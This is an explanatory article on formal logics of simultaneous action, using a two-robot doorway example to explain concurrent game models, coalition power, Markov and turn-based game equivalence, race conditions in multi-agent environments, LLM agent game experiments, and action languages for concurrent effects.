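# Logics of simultaneous action and their use in specifying AI agents that act together

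## What it means for agents to act at the same time

Logics of simultaneous action are formal languages for describing situations in which several agents act at once and the outcome depends on the combination of their actions. An agent is anything that has a choice of actions, such as a person, a country voting in a council, a computer program or a robot. For example, whether a driver gets through a junction depends on what the driver on the crossing road does at the same moment, and a sealed bid wins an auction only if the other bids are lower.

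Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists developed these languages for different purposes. Some describe what a group can bring about, some describe what a particular action does, and some are used to determine who brought about a given result. Most use the same kind of model, which is easiest to understand by starting with the problem that made it necessary.

### Why an action no longer leads to one next state

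A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the purpose requires. When a single agent acts in a predictable world, an action is a function from states to states. If a robot in the left of two rooms goes through the door, the robot is in the right room in the next state. A plan is a sequence of these functions applied in order.

Werner (2025) argues in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* that an action can't be treated as a function from the current state to the next once other agents act too. Suppose one agent's action is the function f, another's is g, and both act in state s. Then f gives f(s) as the next state and g gives g(s), but the world has only one next state, and it may be neither of these. Simultaneous actions can interfere with or help one another. Werner's examples are a basketball player who never misses alone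 but does miss against a defender, and a couch that one person cannot lift but two people can. Applying the functions one after the other doesn't work either, since someone who needs both hands to lift a heavy vase cannot lift it with one hand and then the other.

### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two agents are in the left of two rooms, and the doorway between the rooms is too narrow for both to pass at once. This example of the difficulty adapts one by the computer scientist Marek Sergot, which Li and Ju (2024) retell in *A minimal coalition logic*.

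Two robots, a and b, can each go or stay. If only one goes, it crosses to the room on the right. If both go, they block each other and nothing changes. Once a robot has crossed, it stays there, and the other can cross freely. "Go" therefore means trying to get through the door, which may fail. In one of Sergot's versions, the stronger robot sometimes squeezes through when both try. Here both always fail, so every combination of actions has one result.

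There are four states, which differ only in who is across: *neither*, *only a*, *only b* and *both*. Time runs in steps. A *step* is one tick of the clock, in which every agent chooses one action and the world then changes once. The assumption that everybody acts in every step costs little, because doing nothing counts as an action. Starting from *neither*, the first step has four possible courses:

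| | b stays | b goes |
|---|---|---|
| **a stays** | neither | only b |
| **a goes** | only a | neither |

The row for "a goes" contains two different states, so going is not a function from states to states. Applying the actions one after the other also gives the wrong result, because both robots end up across in either order, whereas neither gets across when they go at the same time.

Agent a's action alone determines a set of possible next states. If a goes, the next state is *neither* or *only a*; if a stays, it is *neither* or *only b*. These sets will be useful, but they cannot replace the table. Suppose that a goes and b stays. Each action on its own allows the same two next states, *neither* and *only a*, so we cannot tell whether a gets across without knowing what the two actions do in combination.

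Simultaneous action is easier to model when each agent controls its own part of the state. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) describes two computer processes, one of which can switch a variable x from false to true while the other can do the same to a variable y. The next state is the new x together with the new y. The state can't be divided this way in the doorway example, because a's position after the step depends on b's action.

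### The general model

The table generalises to any number of agents. A *joint action* is one action for each member of a group, chosen in the same step. A joint action of all the agents is a *full joint action*, such as "a goes, b stays". A *coalition* is any set of agents, which may contain one agent, all of them or none. Its members need not have agreed on anything, so a and b form a coalition even if neither robot has any information about the other.

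A *concurrent game model* consists of a set of states and, at each state, the actions open to each agent and the next state for every full joint action. With k agents in state q, the next state is δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ), where jᵢ is agent i's action. A label on each state lists which basic statements, such as "a is across", are true there. Alur and colleagues call these models "concurrent game structures". *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) calls such models without the labels a standard framework for logics of strategic reasoning.

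In the complete model of the doorway, the robots have four full joint actions at *neither*, as listed in the table. At *only a*, robot a can only stay, while b can go, leading to *both*, or stay, leading back to *only a*. *Only b* mirrors this, and at *both* each robot can only stay. The model therefore has 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 entries. Larger groups need far more because the numbers of actions multiply. Ten agents with two actions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full joint actions at a single state.

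Whether an action is available to an agent is a fact about the world. Li and Ju stress that an action may be available even if the agent does not know of it, does not want to take it or is not allowed to. They also dispute three assumptions in the definition: that every agent always has some available action, that any combination of the agents' available actions is possible, and that each combination has exactly one result. All three assumptions hold for the doorway under the rules above.

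### What a coalition can guarantee

For a system that runs by itself, one can ask whether every possible course of events has some desired property, or whether at least one does. Alur and colleagues began with a further question about systems that share their surroundings with others, which is whether such a system can make its choices so that the property holds however its surroundings behave.

A coalition A *can guarantee* a statement if A has a choice that makes the statement true whatever the other agents choose. The notation for "A can guarantee" is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Over a single step, the choice is a joint action of A, so A can guarantee a statement exactly when some joint action of A allows only next states in which the statement is true.

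In the state *neither*, robot a cannot guarantee that it gets across in one step, because going fails if b goes too, and staying certainly fails. By going, it can guarantee that b does not get across, since the next state is then *only a* or *neither*, and b is in the left room in both. The two robots together can guarantee that a gets across, since "a goes, b stays" is one of their joint actions. The same holds with a and b exchanged.

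The order of the words "there is a choice such that for every choice" matters. Whatever b does, a can ensure that one of the robots is across by staying if b goes and going if b stays. But a would have to know b's action first. No single action of a makes this true for both actions of b, so a cannot guarantee that one of them is across.

The empty coalition can guarantee only what will happen no matter what the agents do. In the doorway example, it can guarantee that the robots are not both across after one step. The coalition of all agents can guarantee anything that can happen.

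Votes fit the same definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the Council of the early European Economic Community, where a proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. No country alone could guarantee that a proposal passed or that it failed. The three large countries together could guarantee that it passed, and any two of them could guarantee that it failed, since the other countries had only 9 votes between them. Luxembourg's vote made no difference to any coalition, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so a coalition that fell short of 12 without Luxembourg had at most 10 votes, and at most 11 with it. All of this holds regardless of what the governments wanted or whether they had talked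 to one another.

The definition uses a demanding sense of "can". In everyday speech, robot a can cross the doorway because it will if nothing gets in its way. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, discuss a looser sense that they credit to the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a person is able to do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions. A darts expert is able to hit the bullseye in this sense, but cannot guarantee it. Herzig and colleagues note that logicians have not yet formalised this notion satisfactorily.

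Guarantees also don't show whether one agent can leave a decision to another. Chen and colleagues imagine two AI-driven robots that send simultaneous inputs to a warehouse gate. Robot a, which has the higher authority, can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision, while robot b can only send "open" or "close". If delegation works, b's input decides when a delegates. If the gate is faulty, it closes whenever a delegates. The guarantees are the same in both cases, since a can guarantee either an open or a closed gate and b alone can guarantee neither. But a can leave the decision to b only if delegation works. Distinguishing the two cases requires recording the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves open, which Chen and colleagues call a coalition's actual powers. A designer would need this more detailed record for a system in which one agent must leave some decisions to another.

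### Formulas and time

Logicians write claims like these as formulas, which makes them precise enough to use in a proof or an algorithm. An ordinary formula joins basic statements with "not", "and" and "or", and its truth at a state depends on that state alone. For example, "a is across and b is not" is true at *only a* and false at the other three states. A *modal formula* contains an operator that makes its truth at one state depend on other states as well.

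The expression ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next (a is across) is a modal formula meaning that a can guarantee that it is across after one step. It is false at *neither* and true at the other three states, where a is already across or has the doorway to itself. Modal formulas can contain other modal formulas. At *neither*, the formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ next ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ next (both are across) is true because the robots can together reach a state from which b alone can guarantee that both are across after one more step.

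"Next" is one of four common *temporal operators*, which describe runs. A run is an endless sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some full joint action. Suppose both robots go in the first step, only a goes in the second, and b goes in the third. The run is then *neither*, *neither*, *only a*, and then *both* forever. Every example in the table is true at the start of this run.

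| Operator | True at a point in a run if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p is true one step later | next (neither is across) |
| always p | p is true now and at every later state | always (a is across if b is) |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later state | eventually (both are across) |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every state before that | (b is not across) until (a is across) |

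"Until" requires q to become true eventually. If the robots blocked each other forever, b would never be across, but the last example would still be false because a would never be across either.

These operators descend from the tense logic that the philosopher Arthur Prior introduced in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives Prior's readings as "it will at some point be the case" and "it is always going to be the case". Prior's operators cover only later times, whereas "always" and "eventually" in the table also include the present state, as they do in the work of Alur and colleagues.

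### Where the theories came from

Theories of simultaneous action draw on game theory, the logics of computer programs, the philosophy of action and artificial intelligence. Game theory, which John von Neumann put into mathematical form in the 1920s, contributed the idea of players who choose without knowing one another's choices. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced games in which play passes from state to state, the origin of the Markov games now used to train learning agents. The logics of computer programs contributed a way to reason about change. In 1969 Tony Hoare gave rules for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds when it ends, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for systems that keep running and responding. The philosophy of action is much older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) traces it back to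 St Anselm. Its best-known modern product is stit, short for "sees to it that", a family of logics about what an agent's actual choice ensures. In artificial intelligence, John McCarthy's work on states and actions in the 1960s laid the foundations for planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. These traditions still differ in what they take an action to be. Herzig and colleagues distinguish logics that identify an action with its result, such as stit, from those that also keep track of the means, such as the program logics. Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) combined two of the traditions in coalition logic, which attaches a game with simultaneous actions to every state of a modal model.

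## Choosing between joint steps and turns

Researchers who train several agents together seldom start from the concurrent game model. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error on numerical rewards. Their standard model, which comes from game theory, keeps the joint step and adds chance and rewards. In a newer alternative, the agents move one at a time. Each model can represent the other exactly, provided that no agent sees another's move before making its own, a condition that is easy to break in a program.

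### Markov games

The standard model goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In each step the players choose actions without seeing one another's choices, each player receives a reward, and the game moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action. Shapley assumed that play would eventually stop with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* extended the model to play that never stops.

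AI researchers took up the model in the 1990s under the name *Markov game*. Until then, reinforcement learning had relied on the Markov decision process, in which a single agent acts in an environment that responds with fixed probabilities. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view solipsistic because other agents can appear only as part of the environment and so cannot adapt.

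Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, defines a Markov game by six parts:

- S, a finite set of states;
- A = A₁ × … × Aₘ, the set of full joint actions of the m agents;
- ℙ(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agents take the joint action a in state s;
- r = (r₁, …, rₘ), where rᵢ(s, a) is agent i's reward;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1;
- μ, the probabilities of the possible starting states.

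Agent i tries to maximise the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its reward in step t. Suppose each robot at the doorway earns 1 in the step when it crosses and 0 in every other step, and γ is 0.9. Crossing in the first step is then worth 1, in the second 0.9 and in the third 0.81, and a robot that never crosses gets 0. The outcome of a joint step can also be random. If a is the stronger robot and squeezes through three times in ten when both go, then ℙ(only a | neither, both go) is 0.3 and ℙ(neither | neither, both go) is 0.7.

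In a Markov game every agent sees the whole state, but in a *partially observable stochastic game* an agent may not. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) presents an algorithm for such games. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a tuple ⟨S, N, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}⟩. N is the number of agents, P gives the transition probabilities, and Rᵢ is agent i's reward, which may also depend on the next state. Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and Oᵢ(aᵢ, s′, ω) is the probability that it receives observation ω after taking action aᵢ if the new state is s′. If robot a's only sensor reports which room a is in, then a cannot tell the state *neither* from *only b*.

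| | Concurrent game model | Markov game | Partially observable stochastic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | one for each full joint action | probabilities for each full joint action | probabilities for each full joint action |
| An agent's actions | can vary from state to state | the same in every state | the same in every state |
| What an agent sees | the whole state | the whole state | its own observation |
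| What an agent wants | no entry | a reward | a reward |
| Basic statements | a label at each state | no entry | no entry |

A concurrent game model lets us ask whether a can guarantee that it gets across, while a Markov game, which has rewards, lets us ask which behaviour gives a the highest average reward. Behaviour with a high average reward may still sometimes fail to get a across. A concurrent game model, on the other hand, contains nothing about what b wants, so it gives no basis for predicting what b will do.

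A Markov game's fixed sets of actions matter less. In state *only a*, robot a can only stay. The game also needs a "go" action for a there, so the designer gives it the same effect as staying. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) restores the restriction in its version for language-model agents by including a list of the legal joint actions at each state.

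### Moving one at a time

In each state of a turn-based game, only one player chooses an action. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* classifies these games as a special case of games with simultaneous choice. Chess, for example, fits the joint-step model if the waiting player submits an empty action on each turn.

Terry and colleagues find this clumsy and prefer to treat turns as the basic case. Their main reason is that a program simulating several agents nearly always updates them one by one, in some internal order, even when its users think of the agents as acting together. The *Agent Environment Cycle* model makes this order explicit. One agent observes and acts, the state changes, and the next agent is chosen according to a function ν, where ν(s, i, a, j) is the probability that agent j moves next after agent i takes action a in state s. The order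 can therefore change during play, as in Uno, where a card can reverse the direction of play or skip a player.

The model includes the environment as an extra participant, numbered 0. An agent's move changes the state deterministically, and only the environment's moves can change it at random. Chance can also decide who moves next and how large a reward is. After every move, each agent may receive a partial reward. An agent's reward for an action is the sum of the partial rewards it receives after that action and before its next turn.

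Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) built *PettingZoo*, a library of 63 test environments, on a turn-based model. Turns make it easier to deal with agents that die or appear during a game, because a learning program does not have to handle lists of actions that change length.

### How each model imitates the other

Terry and colleagues prove that every partially observable stochastic game has an equivalent Agent Environment Cycle game, and the reverse. To turn joint steps into turns, they enlarge the states. A state of the new game has the form (s, a₁, …, a_N), which is a state s of the original game together with a slot for each agent's action. One step of the original game then becomes N + 1 moves:

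1. Agent 1 writes its action into the first slot, and s does not change.
2. Agents 2 to N do the same in turn. Each agent's observation depends on s and not on the other agents' slots, so no agent learns what the others have written.
3. In move N + 1 the environment reads the slots, picks the next state s′ with probability P(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′), and hands out all the rewards.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that each state s has the same probability after t steps of the original game as after t(N + 1) moves of the new one. One more step of the original game and N + 1 more moves of the new one use the same probabilities P, so the state probabilities still agree. The observations and total rewards also agree. Terry and colleagues compare the construction to a card game in which all players reveal a card at once. Nothing changes if the players instead lay their cards face down one after another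 and then turn them all over.

In the doorway example, N is 2 and a step takes three moves. Play starts in the state *neither* with empty slots. Robot a writes "go". Robot b, which sees only *neither*, writes "stay". The environment then reads both slots and changes the state to *only a*. The slots increase the number of states from 4 to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, and ten agents with two actions each would multiply the number of states by 1,024. Taking turns therefore shifts the growth in the number of joint actions from the transition table into the states.

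The written proof has a small gap. Under the definition, an agent's observation may depend on its own last action, but in the proof it depends only on s. The gap is easy to fix because the action is still in the agent's slot when its next turn comes.

Terry and colleagues convert a turn-based game into one with joint steps by adding to each state a record of whose turn it is. All the agents submit an action in every step, and the transition function ignores every action except that of the agent whose turn it is. The reward in a partially observable stochastic game is a fixed function of the states and actions, so to allow random rewards, the new state also records the rewards just drawn at random, and the reward function returns them.

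### Why the robots' moves must stay hidden

The equivalence depends on the hidden slots. The doorway example shows what happens without them, and what happens when a program hides the choices but then carries them out in order. All five versions below start in *neither*.

| Rule within each step | Can a guarantee that it gets across eventually? | Can b guarantee that a never does? |
|---|---|---|
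| hidden choices; if both go, they block each other | no | no |
| a chooses first and b sees the choice | no | yes |
| b chooses first and a sees the choice | yes, within two steps | no |
| hidden choices; a's move takes effect first | yes, in one step | no |
| hidden choices; the moves take effect in random order | yes, within two steps | no |

If b sees a's choice, b can copy it. If a goes, b also goes and they block each other. If a stays, b also stays. Every step then ends in *neither*, so b can keep a out forever, but only by staying out itself.

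If a sees b's choice, a does the opposite. When b stays, a goes and crosses in one step. When b goes, a stays while b crosses, and a can cross alone in the next step.

When the robots' choices are hidden from each other, any fixed plan for a fails if b happens to make the same choices, and any fixed plan for b fails if a happens to make the opposite ones. Neither robot can therefore guarantee success, unless it may toss a coin and success with probability 1 counts as a guarantee.

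Comparing the first three rows shows that an agent that does not randomize loses no guarantees by having to choose first and openly. A guarantee must hold against every reply, so a can guarantee the same things whether or not b sees a's choice. Seeing a's choice changes only what b can guarantee.

In the fourth row, the program processes a's move before b's and closes the doorway for the rest of the step once a robot has used it. "Both go" now leads to *only a*, so whenever both robots try to go through, the one listed first in the program gets through.

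Littman used a fairer rule in a small soccer game. Two players on a 4 × 5 grid each pick a direction or stand still, and the program executes the two moves in random order. A player who carries the ball into the other's square loses it, so the order can decide who has the ball. At the doorway, a random order favours neither robot, but it still changes the original game. When both go, one now always gets through, so a robot that keeps going crosses within two steps.

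### Two faults in published environments

Terry and colleagues developed their model after finding faults in two popular environments. In *Cleanup*, agents on a grid earn rewards by collecting apples, which grow only if the agents clean a river. An agent cleans by firing a beam that travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty tile. The program fires the beams one after another, always in the same order.

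Suppose two agents fire at once near two dirty tiles, one behind the other, and only one agent's beam can reach the far tile. If that agent's beam is processed second, the first beam has already cleaned the near tile, so the second passes over it and cleans the far one. If the agents swap numbers, and therefore order, but not places, the longer-reaching beam stops at the near tile and the far one stays dirty. The positions and actions are the same in both cases. Programmers call a result that depends on arbitrary order in this way a *race condition*, and coding agents that edit the same files can run into it too. According to Terry and colleagues, this one went unnoticed for years.

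The trouble arose because the program did not behave as its users believed. Terry and colleagues blame the joint-step model, but a beam rule that depends on the agents' numbers is a legitimate transition function, and a Markov game can contain it. They recommend turns, in which each agent observes the state left by the previous agent. This removes the outdated observation, but it gives later agents information that they would not have if all the agents acted simultaneously, and at the doorway that information lets b shut a out. When an environment is meant to involve simultaneous choice, the better remedy is the one in the proof, which uses hidden slots and a resolution rule that does not depend on the agents' numbers.

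The other fault concerned the timing of rewards. In *Pursuit*, 8 pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random, and each pursuer that helps to surround an evader earns 5. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures. An evader that had just been surrounded could move away before the check, so the pursuers' reward depended partly on chance. The joint-step view hid the problem because all rewards arrive together. Terry and colleagues fixed it by swapping two lines of code, which removed this randomness from the reward.

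They then trained pursuers four times with each version. With the learning algorithm Ape-X DQN, the new version gave more reward every time, and 22.03% more on average. With another algorithm, PPO, the average gain was 16.12%. Four runs in one environment is a small sample, and the totals are comparable only if both versions counted captures by the same rule. But the result is plausible, since a reward that depends less on luck is easier to learn from.

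Joint steps still have one practical advantage, speed. Stepping through the agents one by one takes more function calls and prevents a program from computing all their decisions in parallel. Terry and colleagues expect serious slowdowns in *PettingZoo* with many more than 10,000 agents, so the library also has an interface that accepts all the actions at once.

### Simultaneous rounds with language models

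Experimenters who let language models play against each other face the same choice. If a program queries the models one after another, it must hide the earlier answers from the later players. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports on 19,200 two-player games of ten rounds each. In half of them, the players exchanged messages before each round. The program asked each player for its message in turn and showed the messages only after it had both.

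Copies of the same model can collide repeatedly when neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In the game Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Without messages, two players based on the model Qwen 2.5 7B both switched actions every round in 583 of 600 games. In 88.2% of those games, they made the same choice as each other in every round. If one player had seen the other's choice first, it could have avoided all of these collisions.

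Other experimenters hide the current round's choices by giving each agent only information from earlier rounds. In *NetworkGames* (2025), every agent receives its neighbours' actions from the previous round, and the program collects all the new actions before updating the scores. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, which goes through the agents one at a time but puts only the previous round's choices and payoffs into each prompt.

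Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, added an explicit waiting point. Fifty agents based on GPT-5 decided whether to take part in an event at a given price, and each agent's benefit grew with the number of others who took part. The program announced the price, let the agents decide independently, and counted the participants only after all 50 had decided. Each agent also forecast the number of participants, which would have been pointless if late agents could read the early decisions. Without a record of earlier rounds, the agents' forecasts missed the number predicted by economic theory by about 6.7 participants (root mean square error) when the benefit from others was weak, and by about 14 when it was strong.

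Even when agents can't see each other's choices, their actions may still take effect in a set order. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent commits to one action without seeing the others' final decisions, and the program then carries out idling and donations before attempts at jobs. This order depends on the kind of action, so it doesn't favour an agent for its place in a list, as the order of beams in *Cleanup* did. A model of the game still has to include the order because it is part of the rules.

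A language model may also return text that contains no readable action. Dilkes and colleagues include this case in their definition, and the program then substitutes either no action or a random one. The choice of substitute can affect who gets through the doorway, since a program that replaced unreadable answers with "stay" would leave the way free for b whenever a's answer failed.

### Actions that take different amounts of time

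In a joint step, all actions take the same amount of time. Suppose robot a needs one second to cross the doorway and robot b needs three. If a step lasts three seconds, a spends two of them waiting, and "a goes" doesn't specify when in the step a sets out. Whether the robots collide can depend on when a sets out, so the joint action doesn't determine the next state.

One-second steps let the designer model the collision, but the state must then record how far b has got. If each of ten agents can be at one of three stages of an action, these records alone can multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The designer must also decide whether b can turn back halfway. If it cannot, a concurrent game model can make carrying on b's only available action until it is through. In a Markov game with fixed sets of actions, all of b's actions must instead have the effect of carrying on. Either way,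 a chooses every second and can respond to a crossing that b has begun and cannot stop, so a gains some of the advantage of moving second.

A simulation can also query only the agents that are free. In *WhatIf* (2026), language-model agents move across a map in groups, and in each round only those in a "discussing" state make decisions. The others keep moving. A waiting group continues once all its members have arrived, and a coordinator's message can return a moving group to discussion. This saves queries and is closer to how people act, but the agents no longer all make a new choice in every round. A claim that a coalition can guarantee something "after one step" is then ambiguous unless it specifies whose step is meant, because in one second robot a completes its crossing and robot b completes only a third of its own.

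## Working out what combined actions do

A concurrent game model lists a next state for every full joint action, so n agents with k actions each need kⁿ entries per state. Ten agents with four actions each need 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Most of these entries are predictable because, as Boutilier and Brafman (2001) point out in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, many actions don't interact. Lifting one side of a table interacts with lifting the other side, but not with picking up a block across the room. Someone writing a specification would therefore like to describe each action once, add details where actions interact, and have an algorithm derive the rest.

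### What an action leaves unchanged

Even with a single agent, a specification must cover what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Lin and Shoham (1992), in *Concurrent Actions in the Situation Calculus*, use the example of painting block 10 blue. A rule that gives only this effect leaves open whether block 9 is still red afterwards. This is the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Writing a separate rule for everything that stays the same could take almost 1,000 rules for 20 actions and 50 facts. Raymond Reiter's solution uses one rule per fact, which covers all actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a vase, which is broken after an action exactly if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Reiter's rule works only if the author knows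 every action that can break or repair the vase.

Simultaneous actions create another version of the problem. If someone closes a door while the painter is at work, a rule about painting alone doesn't cover the set {paint, close}, so the author must add a rule that this set also has the effect of painting. With ten possible actions, 511 sets combine painting with at least one other action, and each needs a similar rule.

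A set of simultaneous actions doesn't always have the effects of its members, because actions can cancel each other. In a puzzle that Lin and Shoham take from Henry Kautz, a thief fails to steal a car if the owner returns at the same moment. Actions can also achieve together what neither achieves alone. If one agent lifts its side of a table loaded with blocks, the blocks slide off. They stay on only if another agent lifts the other side at the same time.

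### Why one order after another is not enough

Computer scientists often avoid these difficulties by *interleaving*, which means treating simultaneous actions as if they happened one after another in some order. The textbook chapter *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* applies interleaving to long actions by splitting each one into an instantaneous start and an instantaneous end, with a fact such as "walking" that is true in between. Two long actions can then overlap in any way, as long as no two starts or ends coincide.

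The chapter's example is a door with a spring handle, which opens only if someone pushes it while holding the handle down. The door opens whether the person turns the handle or starts pushing first, so interleaving gives the right answer. The order does matter for a hot and a cold tap that share one spout, because a person burns a hand only by turning on the hot tap first. If both taps open at once, interleaving gives two different answers and no reason to choose between them.

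Treating simultaneous actions as a sequence sometimes gives the wrong result in every order. In a duel, both duellists can fire at the same instant and both die. But a duellist must be alive to shoot, so in either order only one dies, unless the modeller separates firing the shot from being hit. Similarly, two robots can't go through a narrow doorway at the same time, but either order puts both across.

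### Listing what must accompany an action

Boutilier and Brafman start from STRIPS, a notation from 1971 that many planning programs use. A STRIPS action has a list of preconditions and a list of effects, and anything not listed as an effect stays the same. They add a *concurrent action list*, which names the actions that must, or must not, happen at the same time for the action to have its effects. For example, the list for picking up a block excludes any other agent picking up the same block in the same step.

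An action may also have a *when* clause, which gives extra effects that depend on what other actions are performed with it. Lowering one side of a table always brings that side down, and its *when* clause adds that everything on the table falls to the floor if nobody is lowering the other side at the same time. In the doorway example, the clause for "a goes" would be that a gets across when b is not also trying to get through.

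Leaving the when clauses aside, a joint action is *consistent* if it meets three conditions:

- the preconditions of its members don't contradict one another;
- the effects of its members don't contradict one another;
- every member's concurrent action list is satisfied.

We find the next state by applying all the members' effects together. If the actions have when clauses, their effects can be consistent in one state and inconsistent in another, because which clauses apply depends partly on the state.

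If one action makes a fact true and another makes it false, whoever writes the description must either state their combined effect or forbid the combination. A program can find such pairs and forbid them automatically, but this is correct only if the actions can't happen together. Preconditions need similar care. Suppose one program copies the variable p into q while another copies q into p. Each seems to destroy what the other needs, but if both read before either writes, the variables swap values.

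The notation also makes planning easier. A planner that used whole joint actions would have to specify what every agent does at every step, even when only one agent's action matters. Boutilier and Brafman's planner chooses individual actions and records only the necessary timing, such as "at the same time as" or "not at the same time as". In one of their examples, three agents have six actions to carry out, and the plan allows both a five-step and a three-step schedule. Their planner assumes a central controller and some way of synchronizing the agents, so it doesn't help agents that must plan separately.

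### Sets of simultaneous actions

The *situation calculus* describes change in ordinary logic, with names for situations as well as for things. Result(g, s) is the situation that follows when g happens in situation s. Lin and Shoham let g be a set of actions that all happen at once. They call a theory of g complete if a full description of the situation before g always determines a full description of the situation after it.

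One approach rewrites each action's rule to cover every set of actions containing that action. Under the rewritten rule for theft, if a set g contains "steal", nothing in g cancels the theft, and the owner is not back, then the car is gone afterwards. A *cancellation axiom* adds that "return" cancels "steal". Assuming that nothing is cancelled unless the axioms require it, each set inherits all the effects of its actions that no axiom cancels.

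This solves Kautz's puzzle, in which a car is present at first and gone two steps later. If stealing, returning and doing both at once are the only possibilities, the theory implies that the owner was not back before either step and that a theft took place in one of them, but correctly does not determine which one.

Cancellations can themselves fail. If someone murders the owner at the moment of return, the theft succeeds after all. Lin and Shoham can express this by letting "return" cancel "steal" only if nothing cancels "return". But then assuming as few cancellations as possible no longer gives a unique answer, because cancelling either the theft or the return satisfies the axiom. The specification therefore needs an additional rule for choosing between them.

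Without a cancellation axiom, performing "open" and "close" together makes the theory contradictory, because the door would be both open and closed. The axiom can make closing override opening or make each action cancel the other. Such conflicts may be hard to spot. For example, if opening the door needs a key, the contradiction appears only when the agent has one.

Reiter's single rule per fact also works with sets of actions. At the doorway, a is across after a step if and only if it was across before, or a goes and b either doesn't go or is already across. Ten such rules are enough for ten robots. But each rule must cover everything that can affect its fact, so adding a guard who can lock the doorway would mean rewriting all ten.

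### Rules that override smaller rules

Action languages let the author add exceptions without touching the existing rules. Baral and Gelfond (1993), in *Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming*, extended one called A to cover simultaneous actions. Bornscheuer and Thielscher (1994) give the definition of the extended language, A_C, in *Representing Concurrent Actions and Solving Conflicts*. Each rule has the form "Y causes f if c", where Y is a set of actions, f is a fact or its negation, and c is a list of conditions. A set of simultaneous actions X causes f in a state if:

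1. some rule "Y causes f if c" has Y contained in X and its conditions c true in the state; and
2. no larger set Z, containing Y and contained in X, causes the opposite of f.

Every fact that the combined action X causes holds in the next state, and everything else stays the same. If X causes both a fact and its opposite, there is no next state.

Four rules describe the doorway:

1. {a goes} causes "a is across".
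2. {b goes} causes "b is across".
3. {a goes, b goes} causes "a is not across" if neither is across.
4. {a goes, b goes} causes "b is not across" if neither is across.

If only a goes when the state is *neither*, rule 1 applies and the next state is *only a*. If both go, the set {a goes, b goes} is larger than {a goes}, so rule 3 overrides rule 1. Rule 4 overrides rule 2 in the same way, so the state remains *neither*. Without the condition "if neither is across", a would end up back in the left room if it tried to go through again while b crossed.

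The saving grows with the number of robots. Ten robots need 10 rules for going alone and two for each of the 45 pairs, which makes 100. The full table has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 entries, because each robot is either across, in the left room and going, or in the left room and staying.

Overriding works only when one set of actions contains the other. Bornscheuer and Thielscher describe a door with an electric opener and a dog asleep beside it. Activating the opener wakes the dog, running into the door while the opener is active opens the door, and pulling the door closes it. If all three actions happen together, {activate, run into} causes the door to be open and {pull} causes it to be closed. Neither set contains the other, so A_C gives no next state. This leaves it undetermined whether the dog wakes up, although no rule contradicts its waking. The effect of switching off a light in another city at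 the same moment would also be undetermined.

In Bornscheuer and Thielscher's own version, a conflict leaves only the disputed fact undetermined. The joint action has two possible next states, one with the door open and one with it closed, and the dog is awake in both. This is safer for a large system, where a conflict in one place shouldn't stop predictions elsewhere. But whoever writes the rules gets no warning that one may be missing, because this version treats a conflict caused by a forgotten rule exactly like a random outcome.

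### Variables with several owners

Another approach treats every action as an attempt to set some variables and fixes in advance how the attempts combine. In the example of two processes with the variables x and y, each process had a variable to itself. Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues (2017), in *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games*, allow several agents to control the same variable, and some variables to have no controller. An agent's action is the set of variables it tries to make true, chosen from those it controls. The transition function combines these attempts, for example by making p true if more than a fixed number of agents try to make it true.

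In one example, agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls both p and q, and p becomes true only if both agents choose true. Together they can guarantee that p is true after one step. Neither can do so alone, although each can guarantee that p is false. A committee that votes by majority fits the same model, with all members sharing control of the outcome of every vote.

The doorway example can also be modelled as a vote. The variables are "a is across" and "b is across", and each changes from false to true only if both robots vote for it. A robot that goes votes for its own crossing, and a robot that stays votes for the other's. If a goes and b stays, both vote for a's crossing, and a crosses. If both go or both stay, the votes split and neither crosses.

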